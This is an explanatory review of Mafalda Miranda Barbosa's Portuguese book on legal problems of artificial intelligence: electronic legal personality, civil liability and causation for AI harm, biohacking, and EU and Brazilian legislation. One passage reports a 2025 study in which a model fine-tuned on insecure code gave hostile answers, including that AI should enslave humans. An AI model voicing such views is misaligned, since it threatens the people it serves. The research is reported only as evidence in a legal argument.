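# Mafalda Miranda Barbosa's book "Inteligência Artificial: entre a utopia e a distopia, alguns problemas jurídicos"

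## The book, its author and the legal ideas it relies on

*Inteligência Artificial: entre a utopia e a distopia, alguns problemas jurídicos* ("Artificial Intelligence: between utopia and dystopia, some legal problems") is a book by Mafalda Miranda Barbosa, a civil lawyer at the University of Coimbra in Portugal. Gestlegal published the first edition in 2021 and later a second edition with eight chapters. Barbosa asks whether an AI system could hold rights and duties, who should compensate the people such systems harm, and whether software could replace a judge. She also discusses personal data, disinformation, work and the technological enhancement of the human body.

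Civil law here means the general law of relations between private persons, which covers property, contracts, family and compensation for harm. Barbosa specializes in civil liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm. She took her doctorate at Coimbra and was an assistant professor there when she published *A reforma francesa da responsabilidade civil* (2018), on the reform of French liability law. By the time of *IA, riscos e responsabilidade* (2024), an article for a Brazilian civil law journal, she was an associate professor with the *agregação*, a qualification that Portuguese universities award above the doctorate. She also writes on the foundations of civil law, and the third edition of her textbook, *Lições de Teoria Geral do Direito Civil* (2025), runs to more than a thousand pages.

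Barbosa was publishing on AI and liability by 2020, a year before the book, and some of her readers are Brazilian. *Direito digital e inteligência artificial* (2021), which she edited with Braga Netto and others, brings together Brazilian and European jurists in over 1,100 pages and includes her chapter on harm caused by AI. An earlier collection, which she edited with Muniz, came from a series of Portuguese-Brazilian conferences on liability and ends by comparing the two countries' compensation systems.

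### Two editions, eight chapters

The first edition is certain to date from 2021, because Barbosa cites it in later papers. The second edition's table of contents gives no year, but it probably came out no earlier than 2024. Barbosa was still citing the 2021 edition in a lecture in January 2024 and in the Brazilian article, which grew out of a conference that May.

The chapters are very unequal in length, as the contents of Barbosa's *Inteligência artificial* show:

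| Chapter | Pages | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| I. Electronic legal personality | 11–60 | 15% |
| II. Human enhancement and biohacking | 61–82 | 7% |
| III. Civil liability for AI | 83–176 | 29% |
| IV. Data protection | 177–202 | 8% |
| V. Disinformation | 203–250 | 15% |
| VI. AI and arbitration | 251–280 | 9% |
| VII. The algorithm as judge? | 281–306 | 8% |
| VIII. AI and labour law | 307–338 | 10% |

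The liability chapter is by far the longest, and well over half of it covers what the European Union has done or proposed: a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics, the European Commission's white paper on AI, a second Parliament resolution from 2020, the proposed AI Liability Directive, and the liability of producers for defective products. The proposed directive takes up 26 pages. It would have made it easier to prove a claim over harm caused by AI where the claimant has to show that someone was at fault. The Commission adopted the proposal on 28 September 2022, so those pages must be new to the second edition.

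It is unclear what else the second edition added. The data chapter ends with five pages on generative algorithms, the kind behind chatbots and image generators. Barbosa may have written them after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but generative models existed before 2021, so the pages cannot be dated from their heading alone. The 2021 edition already discussed legal personality. In the Brazilian article, Barbosa refers readers to that edition, from page 7 onwards, for an in-depth treatment of whether AI systems can be legal subjects. None of the second edition's headings mention the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation that sets duties according to an AI system's level of risk. She analysed the Act in the Brazilian article.

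Some chapters have less to do with AI than the book's title suggests. Of the 48 pages on disinformation, 18 are about freedom of expression and 11 about whether the law has any interest in truth as such. Most of the rest concern the liability of social networks. The sections with AI in their headings cover two pages at the beginning and one at the end. Arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute choose a private decision-maker instead of a court, gets more space than the courts do. Both chapters contain procedural or doctrinal objections to automated decisions, followed by objections about method. About half of the chapter on work is about discrimination, and the rest is about privacy and insecure employment.

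Only the second edition's table of contents is openly available online. Readers without the book have to look for Barbosa's reasoning in her open-access papers, several of which cover the same ground. Barbosa (2021), an article in the judicial journal *Julgar* on profiling and automated decisions, shares its subject with the data chapter. *Proteção de dados e responsabilidade civil* (2026) is a later book on compensation for data protection violations. A paper by Barbosa on AI in legal practice has a heading on the collection and processing of data that recurs almost word for word in the chapter on the algorithm as judge. Matching headings are good evidence that two texts share a topic, but rather weak evidence that they make the same argument, particularly if they were written years apart. A search found no reviews of the book.

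### Liability and personality

The book relies mainly on two legal ideas, both of which have a more exact meaning in Portuguese law than in ordinary speech.

Take civil liability first. Portugal's civil code, the *Código Civil Português* (1966), has been in force since June 1967, and its article 483 is the basic rule on harm outside contracts. A person who intentionally or carelessly violates another's right must pay for the resulting damage. This is fault-based liability. Fault alone is not enough, however. As Barbosa (2019), in *Entre a ilicitude e o dano*, explains, the article follows a model from the German jurist Rudolf von Jhering and also requires the conduct to be unlawful, which can happen in three ways:

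- The defendant violates an absolute right, meaning one that holds against everybody, such as the right to bodily integrity or to property.
- The defendant breaks a statutory rule whose purpose is to protect other people's interests.
- The defendant abuses a right of their own.

Someone can therefore be careless, cause a loss and still owe nothing, because the loss falls under none of the three.

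Strict liability is liability without fault. The law imposes it because the defendant controls or profits from a source of risk, and the usual Portuguese example is the motor vehicle. The second paragraph of article 483 allows it only in cases that a statute specifies. Suppose a delivery robot that has learned its own way of moving through crowds knocks down a pedestrian. The manufacturer tested it properly and the operator followed the instructions. Nobody is at fault under the general rule, so the pedestrian bears the loss unless a statute on strict liability covers the case. A Portuguese court cannot impose strict liability just because it considers robots risky. Much of the European legislation discussed in the liability chapter concerns whether and how lawmakers should step in.

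In the Brazilian article, Barbosa ranks fault-based liability ethically above strict liability because it better fits her idea of what law is for. She still thinks strict liability is justified for harm caused by AI, because it can be so hard to show that anyone was careless.

Legal personality is the status of being able to hold legal rights and duties. Human beings and companies both have it. It has little to do with psychological personality or intelligence, and even a newborn child or a patient in a coma has it. Proposals for electronic legal personality would extend this status to autonomous AI systems or robots.

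Jurists distinguish legal personality from legal capacity, which concerns the particular rights a person can hold. In *Direitos da pessoa "digital" ou direitos na época digital?* (2024), a lecture to the Lisbon Academy of Sciences, Barbosa takes the distinction from Orlando de Carvalho, an earlier Portuguese civil lawyer. An entity either has legal personality or does not, but its capacity can be wider or narrower. A company, for example, can own a building but cannot marry, which limits its capacity but not its personality.

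The more contentious distinction is between human beings and organisations. Barbosa holds that the law *recognises* the personality of human beings, whose dignity comes before any statute, but *confers* personality on companies and associations because this helps people pursue a common purpose. An AI system would need to qualify on one of these grounds, and she thinks it fails on both. Her account differs from the formal view, which she traces to nineteenth-century German legal scholarship, that a legal person is whatever the rules designate as one. On that view, a legislature could in principle make algorithms legal persons.

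### Utopia, dystopia and the task of the jurist

The Lisbon lecture also offers the best evidence of what the book's title means. Barbosa delivered it on 18 January 2024 to the Academy's Class of Letters, many of whose members are not lawyers. She therefore put aside the technical questions of liability and intellectual property and asked, in broad terms, whether an algorithm could be a person in law. She was troubled by a growing tendency among some specialists in computing and AI to equate human beings with machines or subordinate them to machines. She observed that many people consider this prospect utopian, others consider it dystopian, and still others see it as the start of a marvellous new world.

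Barbosa's main example of these radical forecasts is the work of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. In Barbosa's summary, nanoparticles would make the heart unnecessary, engineers would redesign the brain, and people would move between several bodies in virtual environments. Other writers imagine scanning a brain and running the mind as software, so that a person could survive death. Admirers of these ideas see an escape from illness and mortality, but Barbosa sees the human being turned into a thing. She calls the outlook "gnostic", after the ancient religious movements that set spirit against matter. The comparison draws on Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a French critic of the singularity, who finds a similar wish to free the mind from the body in plans to upload it.

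Barbosa doubts that some of these forecasts can come true, because she does not believe that a mind can be separated from its body in the way a program can be moved to another computer. She adds that even if they could, not everything possible should be allowed. This second argument gives a role to jurists, whose work she describes as a specifically human task that calls for "our limiting intervention". Her case for legal limits would therefore hold even if her technical doubts were mistaken, which matters because a civil lawyer has no special authority on what engineers will be able to build.

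The jurist Vera Lúcia Raposo uses the same vocabulary as Barbosa in a paper whose title asks whether the AI judge is the future, a utopia or a dystopia. The paper appears in a colloquium volume from the Portuguese Supreme Court by Luís, Martinho and colleagues (2024).

This outlook may not unify the book, and Barbosa is modest on the point. In a footnote to the Brazilian article, she refers readers who want a more general reflection on AI to the 2021 edition, but warns that it offers one only in "very fragmentary" form. The subtitle also mentions only "some legal problems". The contents partly support her description, since the book's long discussions of free speech and EU draft legislation do not obviously belong to the same argument.

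The book is more unified than the footnote suggests. The conclusion of the Lisbon lecture reads in places like a plan of the book. After rejecting legal personality for algorithms, Barbosa says the law should protect people from AI by safeguarding their personal data, which she calls the raw material of machine learning; imposing duties of information and transparency, so that people aren't trapped in echo chambers; restricting systems whose risk is unacceptable; ensuring that the operator or programmer answers for harm; and staying flexible enough to cope with generative algorithms. She then turns to limits on what people may do to their own bodies. This programme covers enhancement, liability, data and disinformation, and its treatment of each follows from the view that law exists for human beings.

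The same view appears in the headings on arbitration, where one section concerns "the inability of the algorithm to act humanly", and in the chapter on biohacking, which ends with law as "the human alternative". It is least visible in the chapter on work, whose headings would suit almost any book on AI and employment. A conviction about human beings connects the chapters more than a theory of AI does. The opening chapter, on whether a machine could be a person in law, tests that conviction most directly.

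## Whether a machine can be a legal person

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to propose civil law rules for robots. Its members feared that a robot able to learn and decide for itself would one day cause an injury that nobody could trace to a responsible human. Point 59 listed solutions for the Commission to study. One was compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, much like car insurance, with a compensation fund for victims whom no policy covered. Another was limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into such a fund. The last, in point 59(f), was a long-term plan for electronic legal personality, under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" with a duty to make good the damage they caused. The resolution did not bind the Commission, which never proposed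 such a status.

Barbosa spoke about "e-persons" at a conference on robots that the Coimbra law faculty held that November. In the conference volume, *Direito e Robótica*, the organiser, Pinto Monteiro (2020), raised the practical problem that a robot has no money. A fund would supply some, but he could not say whether the owners, the manufacturers or even the robots themselves should pay into it.

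Pinto Monteiro also found a possible use for electronic personality. Under article 800 of the Portuguese civil code, a debtor answers for the people he uses to perform a contract as if he had acted himself. The article refers to persons, so a court could extend it to robots only by a very generous analogy, and electronic personality might close that gap. Another gap would remain, because the debtor normally answers only if the helper was at fault, and nobody can sensibly blame a robot. He left the question of personality open. The Parliament itself gave up the idea in October 2020, when a new resolution on AI liability stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

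### The case for electronic personality

The book's opening chapter gives three arguments for electronic personality and then four replies. Barbosa's lecture to the Lisbon Academy uses almost the same headings in the same order, so it is the best available guide to the chapter.

Barbosa begins with how philosophers have understood the human being. Greek and medieval thinkers held that reason raises humans above other animals, but they understood reason broadly and saw people as members of a community. In Barbosa's account, Descartes narrowed reason to deduction on the model of mathematics. Dignity moved from the whole person to the mind alone, and intelligence came to mean the ability to manage information, which a machine can do faster. If dignity depends on how much of this ability someone has, the unpleasant consequence is that a good computer outranks a newborn child or a patient in a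 coma. Transhumanism, the movement that wants technology to take people beyond their natural limits, removes the last obstacle to treating machines as persons, because no clear border between human and machine remains once people carry machine parts or live on as software.

The next argument concerns autonomy. We usually hold people responsible because they could have acted differently. Computer scientists use "autonomy" in a weaker sense, to mean the ability to carry out complex operations in an unpredictable environment without help. Some philosophers think this weaker autonomy is nearly enough for moral agency. John Sullins would count a robot as a moral agent if it had significant autonomy and behaved intentionally. Functionalists require only that it behave in ways equivalent to those that lead us to call a human a moral agent.

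James Moor's 2006 classification, as Barbosa reports it, grades such machines as implicit, explicit or full ethical agents. An implicit agent has its programmer's ethics built in, as would a cash machine designed never to short-change a customer. An explicit agent works out what is right from an ethical model, and a full agent makes moral judgments and justifies them. Only full agents need consciousness and free will, so a legal system that did not require full agency could already count some machines as agents.

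Barbosa sees that the argument from brain research against human freedom proves too much. If scans show that brain activity determines a choice before the person is aware of it, the argument goes, then freedom is an illusion and people are no freer than programmed machines. This would do more to excuse people from responsibility than to make machines responsible.

The remaining support for treating machines as legal persons is the formal view of legal personality. The German jurists behind this view, chiefly Puchta and Windscheid, arranged the law as a pyramid in which lower concepts followed logically from higher ones. Personality became one more concept in the pyramid, and jurists stopped asking why an entity should have it. The formal view therefore allows a legislature to make machines legal persons but gives it no reason to do so.

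### Her replies

Barbosa answers that relation to others, not calculating reason, makes somebody a person. She traces the concept of a person to early Christian debates about the Trinity, in which theologians explained how one God could be three Persons by defining each through relation to the others. On this account, human beings, made in God's image, are persons in the same relational sense. She finds a similar idea in Heidegger, for whom human existence is always existence with others, and in Lévinas.

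Barbosa does not think relation alone is enough, because people can need each other and still be indifferent to each other. Following the Coimbra legal philosopher Castanheira Neves, she adds an ethical requirement that each person recognise the other as an end, with equal dignity, and treat them with care. An algorithm can exchange messages with people, but she thinks it cannot meet this requirement.

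Barbosa excludes machines partly because they lack capacities such as intuition, faith and the ability to judge themselves. But newborns lack these too, and she does not exclude them, so missing capacities cannot be what separates a machine from a child. The difference must be that the child is human, which in her account means a unity of body, mind, spirit and soul. That position is coherent, but it is a premise about persons that no discovery about computers could confirm or refute.

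On autonomy, Barbosa replies that freedom is more than the absence of constraint or a choice between options. A choice is free in the sense that matters to law when it expresses the chooser's personhood, including regard for other people. A machine may often act in ways its programmer did not expect without being free in this sense.

Barbosa answers the neuroscientists with Joaquim Braga's criticism of Benjamin Libet's 1983 experiment. Libet asked people to make a simple movement and to note when they decided on it, and he found brain activity before the reported decision. Braga objects that they were not choosing between different actions and could have moved at another moment. Later neuroscience supports Barbosa's position better than the sources she cites. Aaron Schurger and colleagues showed in 2012 that random fluctuations in the brain could produce Libet's early signal without any prior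 unconscious decision, which weakens the case for determinism but does not prove that free will exists.

Barbosa also denies that merging humans with machines would settle the matter, and her objection goes beyond mind uploading. She argues that a world whose law addressed algorithms as subjects would no longer be a community of persons. Algorithms can follow procedures but cannot respond to a rule as an ethical demand, so law would become a technique for running society efficiently. She cites the German jurist Horst Eidenmüller, who thinks the answer depends on a society's deepest values. In his view, legal personality for robots is hard to reconcile with a Kantian view of human beings, but a utilitarian could accept it. Legal doctrine cannot resolve that disagreement.

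### Which premises are about machines

Two of Barbosa's claims are about computers, so evidence can count against them. She argues that an algorithm's action is always deterministic and traces back to a decision by the programmer, even if learning has modified it. She also argues that AI handles language mechanically, without access to meaning. For both claims she relies on Ganascia's critique of the singularity, citing a 2018 edition published well before chatbots came into general use.

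Her concession on the same page that systems which learn can make choices nobody foresaw already weakens the determinism claim, and later research has made it harder to defend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. No programmer had chosen those answers. The training did cause them, so the model may well be deterministic in the physical sense. But brains may be too, in which case determinism cannot distinguish people from machines.

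The claim about meaning has also weakened. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model internally represented Texas before it answered Austin. When they swapped in the representation of California, it answered Sacramento. This is hard to describe as mere shuffling of words, though a philosopher can still deny that it amounts to understanding.

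Barbosa's claim that AI is incapable of creative interpretation has held up least well. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model wrote proofs that earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since solved problems that had been open for decades. Moor's explicit ethical agents also no longer look hypothetical, since a chatbot can weigh a dilemma against stated principles and give its reasons. It remains unsettled whether any such system is conscious, as a full ethical agent would have to be.

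If both claims fail, Barbosa's case against machines as moral agents is much weaker. Her view that machines have no dignity still stands, however clever they become, because she does not derive dignity from performance. For the same reason, newborns and unconscious patients keep their personality. Most of her argument about companies also holds, since it mainly concerns the purpose of legal personality.

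### What is left without the theology

Barbosa is open about her religious premises. She writes that law needs a framework of values that leads "necessarily" to the Christian sense of transcendence. Two pages later she says that human dignity points to the same relational idea even without theology, because Judaeo-Christian culture has shaped the whole West. A secular reader might say that people can inherit a faith's concepts without sharing the faith, but then the theology explains where the idea of the person came from and does not justify it.

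The Italian legal philosopher Francesco D'Agostino, whom Barbosa discusses at length, offers more that a non-believer can accept. He argues that dialogue is possible only between people who recognise each other as persons, alike and equal in worth. He also describes law as secular and universal, though not free of values.

Mutual recognition does not permanently exclude machines from legal personality. If a future machine really recognised others and cared for them, the principle would seem to favour granting it personality. The principle also does not obviously protect a newborn, who does not yet recognise anybody, unless one adds that every human being counts from the start. Without the theology, Barbosa gives good reasons, based on dignity, to refuse personality to present systems, but she does not show that the refusal must be permanent.

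### Companies have no dignity either

Companies are legal persons even though they cannot love their neighbours, so Barbosa has to explain why an algorithm could not have the same kind of status. She rejects the German jurist Otto von Gierke's view that a company is a real organism with a will of its own, but she also thinks corporate personality is more than a technical device. Following Manuel de Andrade, an earlier Portuguese civil lawyer, she holds that the law models corporate personality on the organisations that people already form around a common purpose.

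A purely functional legal personality is therefore possible, but AI lacks a function that would justify it. Barbosa finds no human interest that personality for algorithms would serve better than existing law, except the operator's interest in avoiding liability. She thinks the law should not serve that interest, because the law treats people as responsible beings. She does not think intellectual property justifies personality either. Somebody must own the economic value of what an algorithm generates, but a program cannot enjoy that value.

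Barbosa argues mainly against Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist. He distinguishes the risks of autonomous decisions, of close cooperation between people and machines, and of many systems interacting. He proposes, respectively, limited legal personality, a legally recognised human-machine association, and a shared fund. To the objection that electronic personality would shield humans from liability, he replies that limited companies do the same.

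Barbosa thinks the comparison with companies fails. She says that limited liability concerns debts, and that someone who commits a wrong while acting for a company remains personally liable. The company is an extra guarantee for the victim. A company also has its own assets. Teubner himself accepts that personality for algorithms makes sense only if they have economic resources and can pursue profit on their own account.

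This argument is only half convincing. A pedestrian hit by a company's lorry can sue the driver and the company, but ordinarily not the shareholders. The owner of an AI system who followed every instruction looks more like a shareholder than a driver. A legislature that created electronic persons could also fix their lack of assets by requiring their owners to fund them.

There is a better argument against legal personality than the one Barbosa gives. If owners must pay for insurance or contribute to a fund anyway, the victim can already claim from the insurer or the fund, and personality would do little more than change who is named as the defendant.

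The book's liability chapter spends seven of its 94 pages on making AI systems themselves liable. That section deals mainly with compensation funds and whether AI systems are moral agents. Blaming a machine would require showing that it was capable of doing wrong, but a fund can pay the victim without that finding, even if machines are things rather than persons. Barbosa wants the operator or programmer to answer for harm, and she insists in the lecture that a human being remains behind the software even when its behaviour is hard to trace back.

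### A right to alter one's own body?

The book's second chapter concerns biohacking, the use of technology to alter one's own body, often outside ordinary medicine. In a heading, Barbosa asks whether there is a right to do this. Judging by the lecture, she seems to think there isn't, or at least not a general right. People may make decisions about their bodies, but she limits this freedom by three criteria: the balance of risk and benefit, the purpose of the change, and whether it involves a loss of humanity.

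Barbosa would prohibit eugenic practices altogether and would require information, precaution and freedom from pressure, including indirect pressure. She also separates technology that diagnoses, prevents, treats or cures from technology that improves performance in order to make someone a different person. An implant that restores a damaged retina would be permitted. An implant that lets a healthy person see infrared light is harder to classify, because it improves performance without obviously creating a different person. Risk and purpose are familiar tests in medical law, but "loss of humanity" is much vaguer, and she does not explain in the lecture how to recognise it.

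Barbosa's use of sources is also one-sided here. She writes that many authors consider posthumanism degrading and a threat to ordinary people, and she cites Nick Bostrom's essay on posthuman dignity. But Bostrom reports those objections in order to answer them, and, as his title indicates, he thinks enhanced beings could have dignity too.

In *Transhumanismo e pós-humanismo*, his postdoctoral work at Coimbra, the Brazilian jurist Godinho (2024) looks for a position between the enthusiasm of transhumanists and what he considers the excessive alarm of their opponents. He regards technology as neutral in itself and expects some transhumanist proposals to protect health without dehumanising anyone. His introduction, where he states this aim, does not cite Barbosa. The two might agree about many actual treatments, but he sees transhumanism as a source of useful proposals, while Barbosa believes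 it is a project with a eugenic purpose at its base.

Barbosa also worries that devices connecting brains to computers might allow companies or governments to read and manipulate mental states. She supports four "neuro-rights" against this: free decisions about using such devices, privacy of brain data, protection from mental manipulation, and continuity of personal identity. In her view, these rights already belong to the general right of personality in Portuguese civil law, so courts could develop them without a new statute.

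### Agreement and dissent

Matos, who also spoke at the 2017 conference, is the jurist closest to Barbosa. Like her, he argues in *Sociedade de Informação, Responsabilidade Civil e Seguros* (2021) that companies have legal personality because human beings are social and need organisations to act together, whereas AI only makes life easier and more comfortable. His section on personality cites Barbosa's 2020 essay on e-persons and a book the two wrote together on the legal status of animals, but not her monograph on AI.

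Since 2017 Portuguese law has recognised animals as sentient living beings, but Matos denies them legal personality because they have no moral dimension. If a machine could suffer, Portuguese law would therefore have a model for protecting it without making it a legal person.

Matos also rejects a compromise that would attach a separate pool of assets to each robot. Someone would first have to decide who must fund the pool, and victims could claim only what was in it, rather than having access to all the assets of the robot's keeper. He prefers to make the keeper directly liable and to require insurance and registration. He would also consider a guarantee fund for cases in which nobody can identify the part of the system that caused the harm. His proposals show in some detail how the law could address most of the concerns the Parliament raised in 2017 without creating electronic persons.

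Francisco Pereira Coelho, who writes about software that negotiates and concludes contracts, is more receptive. According to Matos, he can imagine a future statute giving such programs a capacity to act, limited to their "cognitive" tasks, and points out that companies already have an "anomalous" personality without being human. This is the best Portuguese answer to Barbosa's claim that no human interest is at stake, since businesses have an interest in knowing when an automated contract binds them. But it is not decisive, because Matos treats the software as the user's representative while denying it personality.

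Brazilian writers are divided too. Negri (2020), in *Robôs como pessoas*, stresses the risks of electronic personality and sees it as part of a wider trend towards multiplying legal subjects. His article predates Barbosa's book, so it cannot be a response to it. Divino (2021), in *Inteligência Artificial como sujeito de direito*, allows that an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human being's, might have rights if it claimed them. Barbosa's concept of the person rules this out, because claiming rights would not make the system human. Of these writers, only Matos clearly draws on Barbosa's work on personality, specifically the 2020 essay.

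## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm

If an AI system cannot owe compensation, some person or company has to, and the law needs a way to decide which one. Barbosa spends the first 16 pages of the book's liability chapter on the shortcomings of the traditional rules and another 12 on strict liability. The best guides to her reasoning are the Brazilian article and a later report in French, *Rapport portugais* (Barbosa, 2025), which answers a questionnaire on AI and Portuguese liability law for a conference in South Korea.

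### Why the ordinary rules struggle

AI systems work in networks, so connections can fail and outsiders can break in. In the Brazilian article, Barbosa cites two cases from a European Commission report. Iceland reported a children's smartwatch whose location system could let strangers reach the child. Germany reported a car whose radio software had security gaps that could give a third party access to the car's controls.

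Self-learning is a different obstacle, because a system's behaviour can change a good deal during its useful life, and its user may have done nothing careless. Such systems also depend on data that neither the programmer nor the user fully controls. If the data are wrong, sometimes because another AI system has corrupted them, the results will be wrong too.

Opacity makes all of this harder to prove, and Barbosa distinguishes three kinds. Companies create corporate opacity to protect trade secrets. Cognitive opacity exists because most people cannot understand an algorithm or the language it is written in. Technical opacity comes with deep learning, where even the programmers cannot explain how the software reached a decision. A court can order a company to hand over its files, and an expert can explain them, but neither removes technical opacity.

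Barbosa thinks only some of these problems are new. In the French report, she points out that several causes, some of them unknown, can also combine in cases without AI. She considers it peculiar to AI that a court may find that nobody, whether user or programmer, breached a duty.

The requirement of unlawfulness is another obstacle to compensation. An automated financial adviser can lose a client's savings, or a faulty program can destroy data, without violating any absolute right. The law does not normally compensate such purely economic losses outside contracts.

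### Fault in principle, strict liability in practice

Barbosa prefers fault-based liability but supports strict liability as a concession. She worries that strict liability usually comes with caps that leave some losses uncompensated. She also objects that the EU's approach assumes people can control the risks of autonomous systems, when in practice they often can't. In her example, an algorithm corrupts its own data and then causes an injury. There may be no human at fault, so the victim needs strict liability.

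In the French report, she recommends liability based on risk but warns that strict liability might slow technological development. This can mislead, because in ordinary legal usage liability based on risk is a form of strict liability. In the Brazilian article, she contrasts liability for a defined risk with liability for merely having caused harm and objects only to the latter, which suggests she means the same in the French report.

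The questionnaire included five invented cases, and her answers support her preference. The easiest is a collision caused by an autonomous car, because article 503 of the Portuguese civil code already makes whoever has effective control of a vehicle strictly liable. A deepfake is also easy if somebody ordered it. The other cases are harder:

- When a diagnostic system misses a cancer, the doctor is liable only if using the system fell short of professional standards. Barbosa wonders whether a court could class AI-assisted medicine as a dangerous activity, which would create a presumption of fault.
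- When an irrigation system floods a farm, the law might presume that its user was at fault, but the user can rebut this.
- When an investment algorithm loses clients' money, the claim may depend on whether someone broke the information duties in securities law.

For the farm, Barbosa suggests product liability as an alternative, but neither the existing Portuguese rules nor the new EU ones cover damage to property used only for business. A commercial farmer therefore could not recover the value of the crops that way.

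Until a legislature introduces strict liability, Barbosa would have courts look for fault at an earlier stage, by asking whether the programmer and operator met their duties when they released the system and whether they chose its training data properly. She adds that a system's unpredictability can itself be predictable, so putting a system with an unacceptable risk into operation may be a fault. This approach is sensible, but it narrows her case for strict liability. If courts applied it widely, fault-based liability would cover many of the injuries she says it misses.

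### From causation to imputation

Portuguese courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and then whether conduct of that kind is generally apt to cause such harm. Jurists call the second test adequate causation. Barbosa thinks both tests fail with AI. When the harm has several possible sources, the victim cannot show that any particular one was necessary. Adequate causation is also hard to show when a routine software update looks harmless and does damage only by interacting with another system.

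Since a 2013 book, Barbosa has proposed replacing this inquiry with imputation, in which the court asks whether the harm falls within the risks or duties the defendant had assumed. The court begins by defining the defendant's sphere of risk. Under strict liability, the legislature has already defined it. The sphere covers any injury the algorithm could cause, even an improbable one, as long as it realises the risk that led the legislature to act. A delivery robot running into a pedestrian realises such a risk, but somebody tripping over a switched-off robot probably does not.

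Under fault-based liability, the sphere arises when the defendant breaches a duty and so increases the risk. It contains the injuries that compliance could have prevented, so the court must work out what the duty was meant to prevent. If the operator skipped a required check of the robot's braking software, a collision falls within the sphere, but the theft of a parcel does not.

The court then compares this sphere with those of other people. If victims contributed to their own injury, article 570 of the civil code lets the court reduce or refuse compensation. Barbosa suggests that victims could have duties to choose suitable software, install security updates and follow the manufacturer's instructions. These duties are reasonable for someone who owns the system but hardly for a passer-by. A hacker also has a sphere of risk, but the operator remains liable if it neglected a duty meant to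 keep hackers out, in which case both may have to pay.

Imputation still requires facts, and Barbosa accepts that under strict liability somebody must show that the algorithm played a part in the injury. Under fault-based liability, asking whether compliance could have prevented the harm is close to asking whether the harm would have happened without the breach. The main difference is that it is easier to prove that compliance could have prevented the harm than that it would have.

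### One injury, three possible sources

Barbosa's hardest case is an injury that may stem from the original program, a later update or the data the system collected. She gives no figures, so those in the following example are invented. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, who loses €90,000. A different company controls each of the three possible sources. Experts agree that exactly one source was responsible, and they put the chances at 40% for the program, 35% for the update and 25% for the data.

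If the pedestrian must prove that a particular company more likely than not caused the harm, the claims against all three companies fail, even though one of them certainly caused it. A court would also reject the claims if it required proof that the injury would not have happened without a particular company.

The probability rule has other odd results. If one company had written both the program and the update, its share would be 75% and it would owe everything. If the update's supplier proved that the update was harmless, the chance that the program caused the harm would rise to about 62% (40 out of the remaining 65), and the program's author would then owe the full €90,000.

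Barbosa would make all three companies jointly liable. The pedestrian could claim the whole sum from any of them, and the company that paid could recover contributions from the others. Portuguese law presumes that they were equally at fault, so each would normally end up paying a third. A company would avoid liability if it proved that the injury came neither from its risk nor from a breach of its duties.

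| Rule | Program (40%) | Update (35%) | Data (25%) | Pedestrian receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Payment in proportion to probability | €36,000 | €31,500 | €22,500 | €90,000 |
| Joint liability, after contributions | €30,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 | €90,000 |

Joint liability also protects the pedestrian if a company goes bankrupt. If the update's supplier went bankrupt, she would still receive €90,000 under joint liability, but only €58,500 under proportional payment.

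The drawback is that someone who did not cause the injury may have to pay for it, as two of the three companies in this example certainly do. Barbosa justifies this by arguing that those who control a system should bear the burden of its opacity, which also gives them a reason to be less secretive. That is persuasive for a company that could have kept better records, but less so for a small data supplier that has never had access to the program, because technical opacity can prevent defendants from proving their innocence just as it prevents victims from proving their case.

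Portuguese law does not recognise proportional payment, and Barbosa considers it contrary to the legal system's principles, although it looks fairer to the companies. Her stronger objection is the practical one that courts will rarely have reliable percentages to work with.

Her solution also works less well under fault-based liability, where a company's sphere of risk depends on a breach of duty. If only one company breached its duties, only that one is liable, and if none did, the pedestrian gets nothing.

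### Her verdicts on the legislation

The European Parliament's resolution of October 2020 came closest to what Barbosa wants. Its draft regulation would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. These included both frontend and backend operators. A frontend operator controls a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from that operation, as a hospital might. A backend operator continuously provides the technology, data and support. For other AI systems, the regulation would presume that the operator was at fault.

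In the Brazilian article, Barbosa praises the insurance requirement and the decision to abandon the idea of holding the machine itself liable. She criticises the draft for treating unlawfulness loosely and barely addressing causation. The draft also capped compensation at €2 million for death or personal injury, the kind of limit that worries her about strict liability in general.

The AI Act contains no rules on compensation, but Barbosa finds it useful as a source of duties. Providers of high-risk systems must meet standards on training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Organisations that use these systems must follow the instructions and monitor how the systems work. If someone breaches such a duty, a court could presume fault and attribute to that person the injuries that compliance could have prevented.

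Barbosa also asks whether some of these duties are statutory rules that protect other people's interests. This matters most for purely economic loss. A credit-scoring system trained on poor data might wrongly deny someone a loan without violating any absolute right, but breaching a protective rule would make the conduct unlawful. She leaves open whether claimants can rebut the Act's presumptions that certain systems comply. Her main complaints are that too much depends on which systems the Commission classifies as high-risk and that the EU has not added strict liability.

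Barbosa is harsher about the proposed AI Liability Directive. Article 4 would have let a court presume a causal link if the claimant showed that the defendant was at fault (or the court presumed it), if this fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and if the claimant proved that the output had caused the damage. She objects that once the claimant has proved the last condition, it is unclear what remains for the court to presume.

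Barbosa's objection seems to rest on a misreading of the article, which distinguishes two causal links. The claimant must prove that the AI's output caused the damage, and the court presumes that the defendant's fault caused the output.

Her other objection, that Article 4 mixes a normative question (whether the duty was meant to prevent this harm) with a factual estimate of probability, is better. The presumption applies only if the fault is already reasonably likely to have influenced the output, so it helps the claimant less than it first appears to. It might still have helped the pedestrian. If all three companies had breached their duties, a court could perhaps have found each one a reasonably likely source of the harm and presumed a link against every company that failed to rebut it, which is close to Barbosa's own result.

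Brazil's bill 2338/2023 interested Barbosa because article 27 of the original text made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, but only to the extent of their "participation" in the damage. She asks how a court could measure this when nobody can tell how much each party contributed. Under such a rule, an injured pedestrian could be left waiting for compensation while three companies argue over their shares.

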